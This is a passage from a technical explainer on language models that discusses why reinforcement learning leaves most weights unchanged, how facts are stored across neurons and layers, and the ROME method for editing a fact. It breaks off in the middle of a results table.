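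At this learning rate, a typical step can immediately change the rounded value only of weights that are smaller than about 0.0008 or already close to the midpoint between two rounded values. In the five models, 95–98% of the weights were larger than 0.0008. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes the same contrast between a nearly dense 32-bit update and a bfloat16 difference that is about 99% zeros.

Gradients therefore remain dense in reinforcement learning, and the sparsity appears when the program rounds the result. The sparsity is still real in the sense that the model uses the rounded weights to answer questions. A change in the master copy has no effect until it has grown large enough to change the rounded weight.

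### One step compared with a whole run

The 99% figure is the share of weights left unchanged by a single step of reinforcement learning, while the earlier figures are for whole runs. In *AuroraRL* (2026), a paper on training across distant computers, a single update changed 1.12% of the weights in a 4-billion-parameter model, and almost every matrix had some changes. If each step changed a different 1.12%, a run would change every weight within 90 steps.

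In practice the total grows much more slowly, because many of the same weights change repeatedly. Mukherjee and colleagues examined 21 checkpoints from one run. On average, 7% of the weights differed between consecutive checkpoints, but late in the run only about 20% differed from the starting model. About 8% more had changed and then returned to their starting values. Wu and colleagues also found that the unchanged share falls as training continues. In the list that Zhu and colleagues compiled, the lowest unchanged shares (36% and 38%) belong to a model trained for more than 3,000 steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for even longer and 86% of its weights were unchanged, but it is a far larger model and that figure comes from the looser count.

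### Whether rounding is the whole explanation

Zhu and colleagues tested the role of rounding by raising the learning rate, which makes each update larger. The sparsity largely disappeared. They also cite an experiment by Shenfeld and others in which storing the weights in 32 bits removed most of the sparsity without improving performance on the task. Both results imply that the unchanged weights were receiving updates too small to survive rounding.

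They nevertheless deny that precision alone explains the pattern. The training software accumulates gradients in 32 bits, so small steps in a consistent direction would eventually show. They propose three "gates":

1. Each step of reinforcement learning keeps the model's distribution of answers close to the previous one, which limits how far the weights can move.
2. The structure of the pretrained matrices steers this small movement away from their strongest directions, where a change would alter the model's behaviour most.
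3. Bfloat16 hides the smallest of the resulting changes.

The argument from 32-bit accumulation shows that something stops the small steps from adding up, but it need not be a preference for particular weights. If the steps on the weight of 0.02 went up and down at random, its typical net change would grow only with the square root of the number of steps. A change of 0.000061, half the gap between neighbouring values, would take about 400 steps of 0.000003, compared with 21 if they all went in the same direction. At the learning rate of 0.000001 that Zhu and colleagues used in their own runs, it would take about 3,700 updates, but those runs made only about 600 to 2,000. Rounding and inconsistent gradients could therefore leave many weights unchanged even without the second gate.

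The best evidence for the second gate should come from where the changes fall. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each matrix using only its strongest directions, and called the weights with the largest entries in the rebuilt matrix principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed these less often than chance would predict, and changed small weights more often. But rounding would produce much the same pattern, because a larger weight needs a larger step before its stored value changes. Measuring the directions themselves avoids this problem. In versions of a 14-billion-parameter model with similar mathematical performance, supervised fine-tuning rotated the strongest directions much more than reinforcement learning did. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning disturbs the pretrained matrices less. It doesn't show whether reinforcement learning steers updates away from the strongest directions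 or just makes smaller updates, since a small enough update in any direction would also leave those directions nearly unchanged.

In another test, Zhu and colleagues rotated the coordinates inside some attention layers, adjusting two matrices together so that the model's outputs stayed exactly the same. Two ordinary training runs change many of the same weights, but this overlap fell to chance in the rotated layers while staying high in the untouched ones. So the starting matrices do determine which weights change. However, a rotation also changes which weights are small, so the rounding account also predicts that different weights would change.

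The explanation from familiar training text has a different gap. Familiar text gives smaller gradients, but Adam rescales them, so small gradients do not by themselves give small steps. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, suggest what else might matter. For weight $i$, they define

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right],$$

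where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, and the average is over answers that the model itself writes. $F_i$, the diagonal Fisher information, measures how sensitive those answers' probabilities are to the weight. In reinforcement learning, the expected gradient is the average of this sensitivity multiplied by how far each reward lies above or below the mean. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives $|g_i| \le \sigma\sqrt{F_i}$, where $\sigma$ is the typical spread of the rewards. A weight that barely affects the model's own answers must have a small expected gradient, whatever the reward.

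Before squaring, the sensitivity averages to zero over the model's own answers, because their probabilities must sum to one. Training on such answers may therefore produce gradients that often change sign from batch to batch, so that the steps cancel. That would make the effect of familiar text compatible with the rounding explanation, though nobody in this dispute has measured the cancellation for individual weights. Some of the difference between the two kinds of training probably also comes from the learning rate. Developers usually choose lower rates for reinforcement learning than for supervised fine-tuning, and Miahi and Belilovsky found that rates above about 0.000005 made their runs unstable.

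Rounding explains almost all of the sparsity in a single step. Over a whole run, the sparsity also depends on how consistently the gradients push each weight. Some evidence suggests that the pretrained matrices influence which weights change, but it doesn't yet rule out simpler explanations.

### Runs that change the same weights in different directions

If training on a subject always altered the same weights in the same way, those weights would be good candidates for where the model stores what it learned. Different training runs do change some of the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from one 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that both changed by the number that at least one changed. In the matrices of the thirteenth block, this ratio was 0.55–0.60, compared with 0.37–0.47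 for random positions. Mukherjee and colleagues found that two runs differing only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

These overlaps are well above chance but far from complete. They also don't measure the direction in which each weight moved. For each layer, Wu and colleagues treated all the weight changes from a run as a vector and measured the angle between vectors from different runs. For two pairs of reinforcement-learning models, the vectors were nearly perpendicular in almost every layer.

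The two findings are compatible. The changes (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) affect the same two weights, but their dot product is zero. Two training runs can therefore concentrate their changes on the same weights, perhaps because those weights are small enough for changes to show, without learning the same thing. Two unrelated updates would also be nearly perpendicular in so many dimensions, so the angle alone is not evidence that reinforcement learning tends to produce updates in unusual directions.

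Merging models can reduce accuracy even when their updates are sparse and perpendicular. Wu and colleagues merged pairs of 7-billion-parameter models with standard methods, the simplest of which averages their weights. On grade-school mathematics problems, every method made the two reinforcement-learning models worse than their parents' average, while merging two supervised models produced an improvement. The supervised pair started from low accuracy and had more room to improve, so the contrast may be exaggerated. The reinforcement-learning pair's decline still needs an explanation. Perpendicular weight changes don't prevent such a decline, because they can affect the same output. In a layer that computes $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, one run might change only $w_1$ and another only $w_2$. Those changes are perpendicular and share no weights, yet both alter $y$.

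### Training on facts

Most of the reinforcement-learning runs taught mathematics or coding, so they are a poor guide to where a model would store a new fact. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on questions about locations, grouped by how often the pretrained model already completed the fact correctly. They then tested the fine-tuned models without access to reference texts. Training on more questions could reduce accuracy, which in one group was almost 14 percentage points lower after 1,920 questions than after 240.

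The researchers then ranked the weights of Llama-3-8B by how much fine-tuning had changed them and restored the most changed to their pretrained values. Restoring 20% of the weights improved the accuracy of all five versions fine-tuned on 1,920 questions. For the version trained on facts the model had never completed correctly, accuracy rose from 45% to 55%. Accuracy on the training questions often improved slightly too. Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90% of the updates did not contribute to factual knowledge.

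That 90% is a share of the total relative change, not of the weights. The ranking uses each weight's relative change, $|s - p|/|p|$, where $p$ is its value before fine-tuning and $s$ its value afterwards. The top 20% of weights account for about 92% of the sum of these ratios. This measure can give very large scores to weights near zero. A weight that moves from 0.000001 to 0.000011 scores 10, while a weight of 0.02 that moves by the same amount scores 0.0005. The experiment shows that a fifth of the weights could be restored to their old values without harming the answers, but not whether the other four fifths contained anything useful.

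When more weights were restored, accuracy collapsed. At 40%, some versions failed, one of them falling from 58% accuracy to 7%, and at 60% all of them scored below 4%. The pretrained values cannot be the main problem, because restoring 100% would return the pretrained model, which had stored many of these facts, even if it might not answer as readily in the test's format. More likely, the restored weights no longer worked with those that had kept their fine-tuned values. Fine-tuning had changed the weights together, so a change that looks unnecessary when it is undone with one group of changes can be essential when it is undone with another.

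The effect of restoring layers also depended on their position in the network, even though the changes that Ye and colleagues call redundant were spread evenly over all 32 layers, with about 3% in each. Restoring only the first four layers cut accuracy from 55% to 10% in one version and to below 5% in two others, while restoring any four consecutive layers in the middle usually made little difference.

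Gradients are another way to look for the relevant layers. In *Gradient Localization Improves Lifelong Pretraining of Language Models*, Fernandez, Bisk and Strubell (2024) tested two GPT-2 models on sentences about facts that had changed, such as Joe Biden's move from president-elect to president, and about people and things that were new since pretraining. They calculated gradients for only the words that expressed the fact and compared them with gradients for ordinary Wikipedia text. The factual gradients were 4 to 15 times larger in every layer. The ratio was highest in the early and middle layers, and higher in attention than in the MLP layers.

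Part of that difference must arise because a model makes larger errors on facts it has not learned. The variation between layers is more informative, and Fernandez and colleagues used it to train only the layers where the ratio was above average. In the 110-million-parameter model, this reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 83.4 to 74.6 on changed facts. On material the model had already learned, ordinary training raised perplexity from 55.3 to 64.1, while the restricted training raised it only to 57.8. The gains were much smaller in the 770-million-parameter model. Some of the benefit may come from training fewer weights, whichever layers they are in. A layer with a large gradient could also be retrieving the fact or passing it on instead of storing it.

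### What researchers can infer from the changed weights

An unchanged weight cannot contain anything new, so when reinforcement learning leaves 80% of the weights unchanged, all the differences between the old and new models are in the other 20%. The new behaviour may still depend on the unchanged weights, because the changed ones work only in combination with them.

The inference that the changed weights hold the new knowledge is much weaker. Before training, Zhang and colleagues selected the weights with the highest sensitivity $F_i$ and froze the rest. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model learning mathematics, training the top 0.1% of weights achieved 85% of the improvement from full training, and training the top 5% achieved 99%. Random selections of the same size did substantially worse, so the choice of weights matters. But full training changes far more than 0.1% of the weights, and most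 of those changes are optional, because the model could have learned nearly the same skill by changing a different and much smaller set. Methods that confine fine-tuning to a few weights rely on this.

Which individual weights change also depends on the coordinates used to store the matrices. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the rotated model gave the same outputs as the original, and so had the same knowledge, but training changed a different set of its weights.

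These comparisons cannot show where the model stores a fact it learned in pretraining, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, because weights that fine-tuning left unchanged may hold part of that fact. To find where it is stored, researchers have to examine the trained model while it recalls the fact and interfere with its internal units.

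## Where facts sit in a trained model

A fact such as the Eiffel Tower's location is spread unevenly across a trained model's weights. Researchers can often find a small set of neurons that strongly affects one answer and has little effect on most others. But the model can usually reach the same answer without those neurons, and it may depend on different ones when the question is asked in a different form.

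### MLP layers as key-value memories

The search started with the MLP layers, where most of a transformer's weights are. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the formula for an MLP layer closely resembles that of a lookup memory:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i .$$

Here $k_i$ contains the weights leading into neuron $i$, $v_i$ contains the weights leading out of it, and $f$ sets negative numbers to zero. The key $k_i$ determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the value $v_i$ is the vector the neuron then adds to the layer's output. On this reading, each neuron is a separate memory slot, whereas each fact in the associative memory described earlier was an outer product covering a whole matrix.

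Geva and colleagues examined 160 neurons in a 16-layer model. They collected the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most, and graduate students found at least one pattern in every neuron's passages. Neurons in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a passage ending in "substitutes", while many in the upper layers responded to topics such as television shows.

These patterns are much broader than a single fact. The values were also only loosely tied to particular answers. In the upper layers, a value's top-scoring token matched the next token of the passage that most activated its neuron up to 3.5% of the time, which is low but far above chance (0.0004%). A typical input activated 10–50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-scoring token was not the top-scoring token of any single neuron in it. The layer is structured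 like a memory with separate slots, but its predictions usually come from adding up hundreds of them.

### Knowledge neurons and grammar neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks. Given "The capital of Ireland is" and a blank, their method raises one neuron's activity from zero to its normal value $\bar w$ and adds up the effect on the probability $P$ of "Dublin":

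$$\text{Attr} = \bar w \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar w)\, d\alpha .$$

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this score equals $P(\bar w) - P(0)$, the amount by which the probability of the correct answer would fall if that neuron alone were set to zero. Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least 20% of the maximum on most wordings of the fact.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" reports an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and facts of different kinds shared almost none. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. When neurons were chosen only because they were very active, setting them to zero lowered the probability by 1.5%.

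This is good evidence that the neurons contribute to the answer, but much weaker evidence that a fact takes up about four neurons, because the method adjusts its cut-off for each kind of fact until the average number of neurons is between two and five. The correct answer also kept about 71% of its probability without these neurons. Scoring neurons one at a time also tends to miss redundant neurons. If either of two neurons can produce "Dublin" alone, silencing one changes little, so both get low scores.

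Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, it identified one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". It found the plural neuron for every noun that they paired with "these" or "those". Silencing that neuron also made other plural words less probable, such as "several" and "various", which the search hadn't used. But it lowered the probability of "scattered" too, which doesn't require a plural noun ("scattered rioting" is grammatical). The neuron seems to track words that often accompany plurals rather than follow the grammatical rule.

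Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store patterns of token use and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge. This is partly a dispute about what counts as knowledge. The more useful objection is that the method returns a handful of neurons for any regular pattern, so finding some for a fact is weak evidence of how the model stores facts in particular. Their results don't rule out localised facts, since the grammar neurons and the fact neurons could both be real. Stronger evidence against localisation comes from intervening on the grammar neurons, which changed the word form the model preferred in at most 5.2% of cases. The neurons shifted probabilities, but the rest of the network usually determined which form the model preferred.

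### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for whole internal vectors that carry a fact, instead of single neurons. Their method, causal tracing, runs a model on the same prompt under three conditions. Take "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the program records the internal vector at every token and every layer.
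2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle". The noise is three times as large as the normal variation between input vectors. The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the program repeats the corruption but puts back one clean vector, at one token and one layer. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

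The program repeats the third run for each token at each layer to map where restoring a clean vector helps. For example, "Seattle" might have a probability of 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after the program restores one vector. The corruption then has a total effect of 0.8 and that vector has an indirect effect of 0.4, so restoring it repairs half the damage.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Corruption lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Needle", recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Recovery peaked again at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model produces its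 answer there.

They then blocked the MLP layers from responding to the restored vector. Restoring a vector now had no effect in the lowest layers but still worked in the higher ones. This suggests that the middle MLP layers turn a description of the subject into something the model can read the answer from. On their account, these layers recall properties of the subject, and attention later copies the relevant one to the end of the prompt. They also conjecture that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact, so facts don't each have their own layer even on this "localised" account.

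A clean vector at layer 15 contains everything the earlier layers added to the residual stream. Restoring it shows that the necessary information is present by then, but earlier layers may have supplied it. The map is also an average, and Niu and colleagues found that the division between early MLP activity and late attention disappeared for grammatical prompts and for many individual facts. Hase and colleagues found that tracing scores do not reliably identify the best layer to edit.

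### Several paths to one fact

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) examines which layers must process the name of a person or thing before the model can answer a question about it. In the paper's example, the model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German".

The researchers first find the earliest layer after which the model no longer needs to process the name. They use an operation called locking, which takes the vectors for "Angela Merkel" after a given layer and copies them unchanged into all later layers. Other tokens can still attend to these vectors. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need to process the name any further. In this example, the earliest such layer is layer 9.

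The next step is to find out which of the layers up to that point the model needs. They run a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which produces "English". To test a path of layers 4 and 8, they feed Merkel's input vectors straight into layer 4 and the output of layer 4 straight into layer 8. At all the other layers before layer 8, they substitute the vectors from the Gates prompt. If the answer is still "German", the skipped layers weren't supplying anything about Merkel that the model needed.

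The search skips as many layers as it can with each jump. When it jumped from Merkel's input vectors to layer 5, the model answered "English", so the jump failed. Layer 4 was the highest layer it could jump to while keeping the answer "German", and from there it could jump to layer 8. The search stops when locking the latest vectors gives the correct answer. A second search drops the upper limit (layer 9 in the example), which allows paths that end deeper in the network.

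For each model, Hochman and colleagues ran both searches on 2,000 prompts that it answered correctly. The first search finds what they call the primary path, and the second finds an alternative. Path lengths count the input vectors as one step.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean layer at which the primary search can stop | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Mean length of primary path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
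| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Mean final layer of alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Mean length of alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

Almost all the paths needed several layers, so no single layer retrieves the fact. The "non-contiguous" in the title fits Qwen better than LLaMA, because two thirds of LLaMA's primary paths skipped no layers. The alternative paths skipped far more, averaging 6.46 layers in LLaMA and 10.4 in Qwen. For about a third of prompts in each model, the researchers could join the beginning of the primary path to the end of the alternative path and still get the right answer.

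The vectors at the end of a path were necessary but often not enough. When the researchers replaced them, and those in all later layers, with vectors from the other prompt, the answer failed in more than 94% of cases. When they kept these final vectors but replaced all the earlier ones, the primary paths still failed for 44.5% of LLaMA prompts and 56% of Qwen prompts. In those cases, later tokens depended on information from the intermediate layers. This is a problem for any account in which the model first completes its description of Merkel and then extracts "German" from it.

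The Gates vectors might distort the search by pushing the model towards "English", so Hochman and colleagues repeated the experiment without them, filling the skipped layers with the most recent vectors from the path. The average length of LLaMA's primary paths hardly changed (5.88 compared with 5.91), but its alternative paths now ended at layer 17.73 on average, compared with 13.93. The number of steps looks fairly robust, at least for primary paths, but the location of the alternative paths depends on the search method.

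The study probably undercounts the paths, because it tests only a few of the possible combinations of layers. But nobody knows whether the models use the alternative paths in normal operation. The intervention feeds layers vectors that they would never receive in an ordinary run, and some layers may happen to process them correctly anyway. An alternative path also only has to differ from the primary one, so the two may share layers.

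A layer may be on a path because it retrieves "German", or because it converts the vectors into a form that a later layer can use, so each path is not necessarily a separate copy of the fact. Each layer of LLaMA 3.1 8B contains about 220 million weights. Even if five layers are essential for recalling Merkel's mother tongue, the relevant part of each could be just a few neurons.

### Specialisation in stronger models

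Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, measured how much of a model's MLP activity is specific to a topic. They wrote questions about 525 Wikipedia topics, mainly people, places and events, and tested 20 open models. For each topic, they ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to questions about it and to unrelated questions. They then silenced the top 10–50% of neurons in every layer after the fifth and calculated

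$$\text{specialisation} = \frac{|G' - C'|}{G},$$

where $G$ and $G'$ are the accuracy on unrelated questions before and after silencing, and $C'$ is the accuracy on the topic afterwards. If silencing the neurons for Harry Potter leaves 70% accuracy on other topics and 50% on Harry Potter, and the model started at 80%, the score is 0.25.

Models that answered more questions correctly had higher scores (correlation 0.92). The score also rose with size, from 0.019 for the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5 to 0.184 for the 14-billion version. As a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model was pretrained, the score stayed near zero for the first 210,000 steps and rose mainly after step 610,000. Hong and colleagues compared topics by popularity in two models, and in both, popular topics were more specialised than obscure ones.

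Part of the correlation may be an artefact. Each question in the main test had four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%, and a weak model has less accuracy to lose when researchers silence its neurons. This can't explain the whole correlation, because the two smallest Qwen1.5 models both answered 61% of questions correctly, yet the larger one had the higher specialisation score.

To test whether specialisation helps, Hong and colleagues trained two models further on web pages about ten popular topics. They compared four choices of which value vectors (the $v_i$ above) could change:

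| Value vectors trained | Accuracy, LLaMA2-7B | Accuracy, Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 60% | 72% |
| All | 63% | 73% |
| Those most active for the topics | 67% | 77% |
| All except those most active | 62% | 73% |
| A random set of the same size as the most active | 58% | 71% |

Training only the most active vectors worked best and also reduced two measures associated with invented answers. This is useful evidence that the model can use new material more easily when it is stored with related material. The experiment is a less convincing test of specialisation itself, because it controlled which vectors could change, and Qwen's specialisation score rose only from 0.124 to 0.133, well within the reported spread of 0.03. Ten topics is also a small sample.

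These results are compatible with the redundant paths. Hong and colleagues silenced neurons in nearly all the layers at once, so they probably disabled the backup paths along with the main one. A topic could have its own neurons in each of twenty layers, making it specialised within layers and redundant across them. The specialisation is also coarse. Silencing even 10% of the neurons in 27 layers of LLaMA2-7B means silencing nearly 30,000 neurons for one topic, which might cover hundreds of facts.

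### One fact and several kinds of question

A model that has learned the sentence "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" may still fail to answer "Where was Barack Obama born?" Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, using invented biographies of 10,000 people. They trained one version of Llama-3.2-3B on the biographies and then on questions about half of the people, and another version on the biographies and questions mixed together. The mixed version correctly answered 74.7% of questions about the other half of the people, and the two-stage version about 36%.

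The researchers then looked for weights that both biographies and questions strongly influenced during training, as measured by summed gradients. These shared weights made up less than 2% of the model, and mixed training produced 1.2 times as many as two-stage training. Resetting them to their pretrained values cut the mixed version's accuracy from 74.7% to 8.7%, but the two-stage version's only from 35.9% to 29.2%. Resetting the same number of random weights reduced accuracy far less.

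These weights probably don't contain the biographies themselves. Resetting them ruined answers about thousands of people at once, and the shared weights within attention were concentrated in a few heads. The reset weights seem more likely to help the model retrieve facts about many different people. If so, facts about different people can be stored separately and still depend on the same weights for recall. Some of the collapse may also come from mixing old and new values that no longer work together, as with the restored weights in fine-tuned models.

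In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) asked whether pretrained models use the same parts for one fact across different tasks, such as open questions, multiple choice and judging whether a statement is true. They followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. If every task used the same stored fact, a model that could retrieve it in one task should also retrieve it in any other task it had learned. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could test, the model did not do so by the expected checkpoint. Some of these failures may come from poor command of the task, because they counted a task as learned once the model reliably retrieved just a quarter of the facts in it.

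The second experiment looked inside four models. For each combination of a fact and a task, an optimisation procedure searched for a small set of neurons and attention heads that met three conditions:

- Silencing the set should stop the model from answering correctly.
- Silencing it should not affect the same fact in other tasks, or other facts in the same task.
- Copying the set's activity into a prompt that has placeholders instead of the subject's name should bring the answer back.

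The procedure found such sets for most combinations. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, silencing a set for countries' official languages reduced accuracy on its target by 29–89%, depending on the task. The effect on other tasks and facts was at most 8%. Copying the set's activity into the damaged prompt recovered 69–102% of the lost accuracy. The researchers had required the sets for different tasks not to overlap, but they overlapped little even without this requirement.

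This is some of the best evidence that single facts can be causally localised, because it tests for side effects on both related questions and other facts. It is weaker evidence that the model stores a separate copy of a fact for each task, because the search favours sets of neurons that leave the other tasks unaffected. If all the tasks used one common store, the search could still find the neurons that carry the fact from the store into multiple-choice answers and leave out the store itself. The copying test doesn't rule this out, since the copied activity may already contain the result of the lookup.

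Some tasks were also easier to separate than others. Elhelo and colleagues defined an entanglement score that is zero when silencing a set destroys performance on its target task and harms nothing else. The score averaged 0.11 for tasks in which the model had to produce the answer and 0.21 for tasks in which it only had to recognise it.

### Neurons, layers and learned features

Whether a fact looks local depends heavily on whether researchers examine layers or neurons. A fact looks spread out across layers because it needs several of them, even if it needs only a few neurons in each. A single neuron may have a very large effect on whether the model recalls a fact, but it may do something other than store that fact.

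Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched Qwen2.5-7B for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to each of 200 well-known people, places and other entities, whatever the prompt asked about it. For 99% of the entities, that neuron was in the first six layers. The neuron for Barack Obama, in layer 2, also responded to most misspellings of his name. When they multiplied its activity by −3, a measure of the model's recall about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the same measure for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The chosen neuron passed this kind of test for 131 of the 200 entities.

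They also tried to make the model recall a person without seeing the name. In questions such as "Who is the spouse of X?", they gave X the vector of an average entity and then activated the Obama neuron. Across 109 questions the model could answer when it saw the name, the correct answer was among its top five tokens 63.3% of the time. When they activated a neuron for the wrong entity, the rate was 1.8%.

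A single neuron can't contain everything the model has learned about Obama, so it is more plausibly a switch that identifies him to later layers, which then supply his wife, birthplace and party. This fits the paths that Hochman and colleagues found, where several layers have to process a name before the answer is available. The switches aren't perfectly separate, since Japan and the Empire of Japan share a neuron. The interventions were also stronger than ordinary silencing. A factor of −3 reverses the neuron's signal instead of removing it, and in the second experiment the researchers chose the best strength for each entity. The effects were weaker and less consistent in most of the other models they tested.

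Because of superposition, the most natural unit may be a direction in the space of neurons instead of any single neuron. Sparse autoencoders, mentioned earlier as a tool for estimating such directions, approximate each internal vector $h$ as

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i ,$$

where $b$ is a fixed vector, the $d_i$ are learned directions, usually called features, and training keeps most of the strengths $z_i$ at zero.

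The main doubt is whether these features belong to the model or to the autoencoder. One reason is that nearly random autoencoders score highly, as described earlier. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the features also depend on how many the researcher allows to be active at once, and that a badly chosen number mixes related features together. The features also leave out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which could include part of a fact.

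Learned features may not be much easier to interpret than ordinary neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that the gap between them and MLP neurons is small. Researchers can test whether a feature affects a correct answer by switching it off and seeing if the answer changes. But Makelov and colleagues showed that pushing a model along a learned direction can change its behaviour through a route it doesn't normally use. A feature is also a pattern of activity, so a clean feature for the Eiffel Tower does not imply that there is a clean set of weights to edit.

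### What redundancy implies

Redundancy can make a fact look more spread out than it is. If three separate groups of neurons can each produce "Paris", a researcher who silences any one group sees no change, and after enough failures might conclude that the fact is everywhere, even though silencing all three would remove it. Silencing one part at a time can't distinguish a fact with a few copies from a fact spread over the whole network, but researchers can tell them apart by restoring single parts or silencing several together.

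Elhelo and colleagues found signs of such alternatives when they let a model reason step by step before answering. For questions about which country a landmark is in, silencing the task's set of neurons and attention heads cut the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B by 20–72% when it answered directly, but only by 12–30% when it reasoned first. Reasoning also made the model more dependent on the sets for other tasks. Silencing the most damaging of those sets cut accuracy by 11–31%, compared with at most 8% for direct answers. The model apparently recovered the fact through parts it normally uses for other kinds of question. They didn't count how many such sets exist for a fact, so the typical number is still unknown.

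Even three hundred neurons would be a small part of the model. The small sets of neurons for official languages could be used to remove one answer while leaving the others nearly intact, which would be impossible if a fact depended equally on every weight. The literal claim that every fact is stored across all the weights is therefore false for the facts in these experiments. Those were mostly prominent facts that the models already answered well, and they may not be typical. Hong and colleagues found less specialisation for obscure topics, so a fact that appeared only a few times in training may be harder to separate from related facts.

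Redundancy makes facts hard to delete, because any route a researcher misses may still produce the answer. Replacing a fact could be easier, because the new answer only has to outweigh the old one at some point that all the important routes pass through.

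## Changing a fact by rewriting chosen weights

Replacing a fact is much easier than finding where a model stores it. Researchers can make a model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome by altering a single weight matrix. Most of the model's other answers stay the same, which is good evidence against strong entanglement. But in recent experiments such edits worked in almost any layer, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model stored the original fact.

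### ROME: one fact in one matrix

Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, in 2022 to check the results of their causal tracing. Tracing had suggested that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its middle MLP layers, so rewriting one of those layers should change a fact. ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as an associative memory like the one described earlier. Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome takes four steps:

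1. Choose a layer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, edits carried over best to new wordings at the 18th.
2. Compute a key for the subject. The program runs the model on texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and records the activity of the layer's neurons at the last token. It averages over 50 random openings, because the activity also depends on the preceding words.
3. Solve for the value. With all the weights fixed, gradient descent searches for a vector that would make the model answer "Rome" if the layer produced it at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats it as a tower.
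4. Change the matrix so that the key returns the new value.

The last step uses the formula

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},$$

where $k_*$ is the key, $v_*$ is the new value, and $C$, the key covariance, is the sum of $kk^\top$ over the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text. The factor $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the output the layer should give and the one it gives now. The denominator scales the change so that $\hat W k_*$ is exactly $v_*$. Neither protects other facts. That depends on $C^{-1}$, which turns the change away from directions that many other keys use. For any other key $k$, the output moves by the same gap multiplied by

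$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

In the earlier example, the keys for the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre overlapped by 0.6, and a plain outer-product edit moved the Louvre to Rome as well. In two dimensions, those keys could be (0.894, 0.447) and (0.894, −0.447). If the memory holds only these two, $C$ has 1.6 and 0.4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so $C^{-1}k_*$ is (0.559, 1.118). Its dot product is 1 with the Eiffel Tower's key and 0 with the Louvre's. The Louvre now stays in Paris because the edit gives more weight to the second coordinate, which distinguishes the two landmarks.

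Once the other keys span every dimension, any change to the matrix alters the output for at least one of them. The formula then minimizes the total squared change in the old outputs, assuming the original matrix was itself a least-squares fit to the old facts. This total is taken over ordinary text, so the formula does little to limit changes to the outputs for keys that rarely occur there.

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 facts with false replacements. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. For neighbouring subjects, which share the original answer, the true answer should stay ahead. The results for 7,500 facts in GPT-2 XL were:

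| Method | False answer ahead | Ahead in new wordings | True answer ahead for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
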